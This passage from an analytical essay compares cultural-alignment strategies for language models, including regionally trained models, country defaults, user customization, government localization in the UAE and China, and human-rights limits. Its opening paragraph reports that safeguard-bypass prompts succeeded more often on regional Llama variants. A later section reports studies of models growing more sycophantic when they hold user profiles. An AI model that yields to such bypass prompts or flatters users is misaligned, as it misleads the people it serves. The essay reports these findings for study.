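The researchers also had native speakers rate longer answers from 1 to 5 for cultural fit. GPT-4o scored higher on Korean questions, 4.8 to 4.3, but HyperClovaX scored higher when continuing a passage from a Korean novel, 4.7 to 4.3. With only 15 raters for all six languages, neither gap means much. More surprisingly, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards worked about two to three times as often on the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama as on the original.

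Newer projects have had more success. The larger SEA-LION v4.8 model, released in 2026, scored higher on cultural tests than the Nvidia Nemotron 3 model it was built on in all seven languages that AI Singapore examined. Scores rose from 53.1 to 71.7 in Filipino, from 18.8 to 47.5 in Tamil and from 0 to 37.7 in Burmese, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. The smaller model improved in four languages, stayed at 0 in Burmese and got worse in Tamil and Thai. One cause of the uneven results is that Nemotron splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION model did, so the model learns less from the same amount of training.

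This is good evidence that regional training can work, and the gains are much larger than the Indian models' gains on tests of customs. It's weaker evidence about values, because the benchmark is AI Singapore's own, the comparison is only with Nvidia's models, and most of the cultural questions test whether a model understands how things in a culture relate. The Filipino test comes closest to testing values, because the model has to write a culturally appropriate reply to an everyday situation. The training method may also limit how far the model's values can move. In the last stage, the model writes answers and learns, word by word, what a stronger teacher model would have preferred. The teacher is another Nvidia model, so its defaults could pass to SEA-LION along with its skills.

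Yao and colleagues measured the values of AI models, including five recent ones from Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and compared them with those of more than 900 people from those countries and China. They also trained separate versions of Qwen3.5 for particular countries, using survey answers, invented conversations or replies that local people had rated highly. Global, regional and specially trained models all gave questionnaire answers closer to people's when told which culture to represent, but a substantial gap remained in every group. A random sample of people from a country still represented its values much better than the models did, including those trained for that purpose.

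*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found, by contrast, that American and Chinese models' responses to statements from real debates reflected the values of the country that built them. Changing the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. If so, a country that trains models from scratch on plenty of its own text may get local values without specifically training for them. That would fit the explanation that the Indian models lacked Indian pretraining text. But it's hard to reconcile with the survey results from Liu and colleagues, who found that China was among DeepSeek-R1's worst matches. The debate study scored values on a different scale and relied on automatically generated labels, so the disagreement may come from the methods.

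### Who chooses a country's defaults

Even if developers learn to give a model any set of values, someone still has to choose which ones, and the candidates are mostly companies and governments.

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published in February 2026, OpenAI argues that few countries can build a leading model, so most will want to adapt one. It gives the example of a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI says it won't allow its models in any country to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes".

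OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. The answer must also identify any added information.

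On the same day, Albergotti reported in Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that would fit the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the government's own use. Everyone else in the UAE would still get the global ChatGPT, but OpenAI would remove some content to comply with Emirati law and show users a notice when it did.

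The Estonian and Emirati projects are both localization, but they raise different problems. A curriculum is public and parents can object to it, whereas a government wants people to hear its political line whether or not they agree. OpenAI says the Emirati version is for government use. That would reduce the number of people affected, but it may also exempt the product from the company's promises about balance and disclosure, which cover only what it offers directly to consumers. OpenAI's rules on manipulation and civic participation would still apply, but whether they prohibit a chatbot that favors the monarchy depends on how the company interprets them.

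Disclosure also works better for omissions than for slant. A model can include a notice that it left out a passage about gay rights, but it is much harder to disclose the slant in an answer that mentions a ruler's achievements first and his critics last.

In China, following the government's choice of values is a legal duty. Article 4 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services requires anyone who provides or uses such services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It also forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China, whoever makes the model.

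A foreign company that refuses such requests has no better claim than a government to decide what Indians or Emiratis hear by default. Indian voters can remove their government, but they have no vote over the OpenAI staff who write and approve the company's principles. An American company that refused an elected government's request for a default closer to its citizens' views would be substituting its own judgment for theirs.

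That reply undermines the idea that a global default is neutral, but it doesn't give governments the authority that companies lack. It is weakest where people can't vote their rulers out, as in China and the UAE. Governments, unlike companies, can also forbid the alternatives. Under the reported plan, an Emirati who dislikes the official chatbot could use the ordinary one. A Chinese user can change companies, but every lawful public service has to follow the same rule. With a country default, people in that position still have to worry about a single ideology, but it is their government's instead of a company's.

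Cultural alignment aims to match what a people think, so it offers a way to distinguish their values from their government's position. Outsiders could compare a localized model's answers with a representative survey of residents and publish the result. This would work for questions about marriage or religion, but much less well for opinions of the monarchy or the ruling party, which people may not share honestly with an interviewer.

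## Whether country defaults or individual customization fit people better

A country default can suit people only as well as their country predicts their values. If most Russians agree with each other and disagree with the rest of the world, a setting for Russia will suit most Russian users. If Russians disagree among themselves about as much as people everywhere do, the setting will hardly help.

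### How well a country predicts a person's values

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model questions from the European Social Survey on subjects such as trust, climate change and gay rights. They scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, from 0 to 1, and then tried to predict these scores.

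Country alone explained 27.8% of the variation in scores for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.3% for Mistral Large, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. That is about as much as, or more than, 15 personal characteristics such as education, income and religion explained together. Country and all 15 characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst. Adjusting for the mix of people in each country barely shrank the differences between countries, so they don't arise just because some populations are richer or less religious.

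These figures describe how well a model suits people, which isn't quite the same as what people value, because someone more conservative than the model can get the same score as someone more liberal. The figures also depend on the questions asked. On 21 questions about personal values, which ask people how much they resemble a described character, country explained much less for most of the models.

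Studies of values themselves also find wide variation within countries. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Yao and colleagues gave a values questionnaire to more than 150 people in each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Demographic groups in the same culture, such as age groups or regions, differed by an average of 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Chance probably inflates the figure for demographic groups somewhat, because each group is only part of a fairly small sample.

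Countries still matter, since people's survey answers often indicate where they come from. When Agarwal and colleagues built their PLURAL dataset, they trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a person came from, using only that person's survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Both results can be true because small differences add up. Suppose that, for each of 41 unrelated statements, 60% of people in one country agree and 40% in another do. Knowing someone's country explains only 4% of the variation in answers to any one statement, and lets us guess that answer correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%. But if we see all 41 of a person's answers, we can guess their country correctly about 90% of the time. A country default relies on the harder guess, from country to answer, so it will do better than a foreign default on average and still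 be wrong about many people.

### Counting the people each default fails

How much better it does depends on the question. One example is the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy from Anthropic's study. This example assumes that a model has to pick one, that its answer fails everyone who disagrees, and, for simplicity, that everyone who didn't choose the economy chose democracy.

A worldwide default of "democracy" fails 83% of Russians, while a Russian default of "the economy" fails 17%. Now suppose we keep the worldwide default but let people change it, and that a share *c* of users do so, whatever their view. The default then fails 0.8308 × (1 − *c*) of Russians. To do as well as the Russian default, we need

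0.8308 × (1 − c) = 0.1692

which gives *c* = 0.80. So 80% of Russian users would have to change the setting. If only people who dislike the default bother to change it, the required number is smaller, but it is still 66% of all users.

Most people probably won't customize their model's values. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which about three quarters of regular chatbot users said they don't adjust the tone settings. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason, since 89% of the sample rated their digital skills as good or very good. More people might customize values than tone, because they may care more about a model's politics than its friendliness. If a quarter of users customized their model's values, the shares of people it failed would be as follows.

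| Default | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Democracy" everywhere, no customization | 83% | 49% | 41% |
| Country's majority answer, no customization | 17% | 49% | 41% |
| "Democracy" everywhere, 25% customize | 62% | 37% | 31% |
| Country's majority answer, 25% customize | 13% | 37% | 31% |

The country default makes a large difference in Russia but none in Turkey or the United States, where most people already agree with the worldwide default. In Turkey, any single answer is wrong for nearly half the population, and only customization can reduce that share. Combining the two remedies (last row) is best or ties for best in every country.

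All this assumes the model must take a side. If it explains the case for each answer instead, it contradicts nobody and fails only the people who wanted a verdict. In Turkey, a neutral answer beats either verdict if it fails fewer than 49% of people. In Russia, it beats the majority answer only if it fails fewer than 17%. Some people do want a verdict, as the Arabic raters who marked answers down for excessive neutrality show, and their share probably varies a lot by topic. Neutrality therefore removes most of the case for country defaults on questions that divide a country, and less of it where a country largely agrees.

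Counting failures also ignores how bad each one is. In Indonesia, where 93% of people call homosexuality morally wrong, a chatbot that gave the majority's verdict would fail very few people by this count. But a gay Indonesian whose chatbot tells him he is immoral has a much stronger complaint than a neighbor who wanted only one side and heard both.

### What models do with information about their users

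Country defaults and individual customization both require a model to act on what it learns about a user. The simplest way to set a country default is to tell the model where the user lives. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries in the languages spoken there. They collected 21,008 answers from four models. Some prompts stated the user's country ("I am from ..."), some asked the model to answer as if it were from that country, and some asked how someone from there would answer.

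The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap between the model's answers and those of people in the country, compared with an English prompt that named no country.

| Model | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

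GPT-5.4 evidently had a fair amount of information about what people in these countries think, but hardly used it when a user mentioned being from one of them. Its answers changed, but not much toward that country's opinions. Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and improved more on religion than on trust in institutions or democracy.

The small numbers in the "I am from" column aren't obviously a fault. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model should adjust its answer to a user's country. Somebody who mentions being Jordanian and asks about religion hasn't asked for the average Jordanian opinion, and may have left Jordan to get away from it. But a company that wants country defaults can't get them just by giving the model the user's location.

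Training a model on a country's values works better than telling it the user's country. Agarwal and colleagues turned survey answers into invented conversations and used them to train a separate version of a small Llama model for each of five countries. On a different set of cultural measures, training brought the model's scores 15.7% closer to Japan's and 27.7% closer to India's, while telling the original model the user's country made no statistically significant difference. In blind comparisons with the original model, Indians and Japanese picked the trained model's answer as more typical of their country about 70% of the time. Brazilians did so 58% of the time, which could be chance. However, the five trained models remained far more alike than the countries are, with only about 18% as much variation.

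Customization also has a technical problem. The obvious design is a settings page where users say how much they value things like tradition or independence. Yao and colleagues tested whether such answers predict what people want in practice. Participants answered a questionnaire about their values and ranked the values that should guide the response to a concrete situation. When the researchers used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher, they were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

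One reason is that priorities change with the topic. Participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but did the reverse for personal life choices. A model that learned from a questionnaire that someone values conformity could give her bad career advice. Some of the weakness may come from the method, since an AI model had to translate the values people chose into the questionnaire's categories.

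Abels and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Adding people's answers about their values improved predictions on average in every country. But they were predicting answers to other survey questions, which are about as abstract as the answers they started with. Together, these studies suggest that a short list of someone's values is a reasonable guide to their opinions but a poor guide to the advice they want. Good customization would have to work topic by topic or rely on users to say what they want when they ask.

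### Shared expectations, minorities and dissenters

Yao and colleagues' main reason for aligning models with communities is that people in a community share expectations. These expectations matter a great deal in advice about family and work. If someone asks whether to turn down a job to stay near her parents, an adviser who considers only what she wants might recommend something that damages relationships she depends on.

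The best reply is that she needs the model to know the local expectations, but it doesn't have to share them. A model can explain that her family will probably see the move as abandonment, suggest how to raise it with them, and still let her decide how much that matters. Yao and colleagues' own data support this distinction. They asked participants what they personally valued and what they thought their community expected, and the answers were similar but not the same. When models imitated members of a culture, their answers were almost always closer to the perceived expectations than to people's personal values. A country default built by imitation could therefore hold people to norms that many of them privately don't endorse.

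This reply only partly succeeds. If a user doesn't say how much her parents' wishes count, the model still has to give them some weight when advising her, and the weight an American would typically give them isn't neutral. Shared expectations are therefore a good reason to use local knowledge everywhere, but a weaker reason to use local values when the user hasn't indicated her own.

The argument for customization is that it protects the many people whose views are unusual where they live. Wightman and colleagues found that, of all the demographic groups they examined, the models matched Muslims worst. They also found that the models matched richer and better-educated Europeans better than poorer and less-educated ones. A default for Sweden based on the average Swede might not help Swedish Muslims.

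Customizing by subgroup instead of country helps only partly. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the most common answer of demographic subgroups in Singapore 57.4% of the time. Training other models on survey data raised their accuracy for subgroups absent from the training data, but by some measures it also widened the gaps between subgroups. Even a model that always predicted the most common answer among young Malay women would be wrong about those who disagree with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which models asked to play someone with an unexpected combination of traits and views could fall back on stereotypes. A model might similarly stereotype a devout person who supports abortion rights.

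Dissenters can override a country default, as its defenders can point out, but only if the setting exists, and a government that controls the default may not permit it. Relying on overrides also puts the burden on the people least able to bear it. An atheist in a country that punishes leaving the majority religion has good reason not to record that preference in an account.

### Flattery, like-minded views and personal data

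A model that adapts to its user may simply agree with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that several models agreed with users more when they had a profile built from past conversations. They also mirrored users' perspectives more when the context revealed more about them. But profiles didn't increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it was bad at building them, and information about the user didn't increase agreement in GPT-5.1.

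Customization doesn't have to work this way. The same paper recommends that a model discussing politics recognize the user's views and also bring in other views where appropriate. A religious user might want advice consistent with her faith and still want to know when her argument is bad. But a company can't easily tell whether users like an answer because it respects their values or because it praises their reasoning, and agreement is easier to produce than respect for their values.

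A related fear is that customization will leave people hearing only views like their own. There is some evidence that people want this. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026) cites research in which users sometimes customized an AI companion to mirror their own traits and preferences. That research concerns companions more than political advice, and it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more extreme. Country defaults have a similar problem. If a model repeats each country's majority opinion, most people will hear what their neighbors already think, without having chosen to. Customization at least lets a user ask for disagreement.

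The objection about personal data is harder to answer. A country default requires only the user's country, which the company usually knows already. Yao and colleagues point out that capturing individual values requires a lot of data about each person, which is costly to collect. The data is also sensitive, since an abusive government or employer would want a record of someone's views on religion, sex and politics.

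Customization methods differ in how much personal data they need. *Offscript* (2025) lists four that the leading companies offer: written instructions, chat history, preset styles and personal details. Chat history takes the least effort, so it best addresses the worry that people never change their settings. It is also the most intrusive, which creates a tradeoff between reaching more people and collecting less information about them. A written instruction reveals only what the user chooses to disclose, and it can be short. Any user could have typed the single sentence that raised Gemini's score with Arabic raters.

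### A human-rights limit

Some countries and people hold values that would harm others if a model endorsed them. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models are more likely to endorse such values as they move away from Western ones. They put World Values Survey questions to five models and had three models judge whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. BLOOM and Qwen, the two least Western models, had violation rates of 15.6% and 14.0%, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.

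That is weak evidence of a general tradeoff. GPT-3.5, which was among the most Western of the five, had a rate of 13.9%, about the same as Qwen's. Llama 3 was also more Western than Qwen and had a higher rate, 14.7%. BLOOM and Qwen both did better than GPT-3.5 when judged by the Southeast Asian nations' human rights declaration instead. These are old models, and some of the answers counted as violations only describe what happens. For example, one model was marked down for stating that opposition candidates are fairly often prevented from running in elections, which is true in many countries.

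Zhou and colleagues report survey results in which 91% of New Zealanders, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan, say it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A model that matched Tajik opinion would usually say that such violence can sometimes be justified. Agarwal and colleagues' dataset has the same problem by design. If a survey respondent thought men should have more right to a job than women, the dataset includes conversations defending that view.

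This suggests a limit on both country defaults and individual customization. The wife has rights regardless of what a national majority believes or what her husband prefers, so neither the majority nor her husband should be able to make a model endorse violence against her. OpenAI already sets some limits that neither governments nor users can change. With such a limit, a model could still report what people in Tajikistan believe, and users could still decide how to run their own lives.

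It is harder to decide where to set the limit. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the answers by hand, they agreed 88% of the time. They disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination, including whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights. Countries also differ most on these subjects, so a broad limit would bring back much of the Western default. A narrow limit, covering things like slavery and violence, would be easier to defend to people everywhere, but it would leave divorce, premarital sex and what children owe their parents to defaults and settings.
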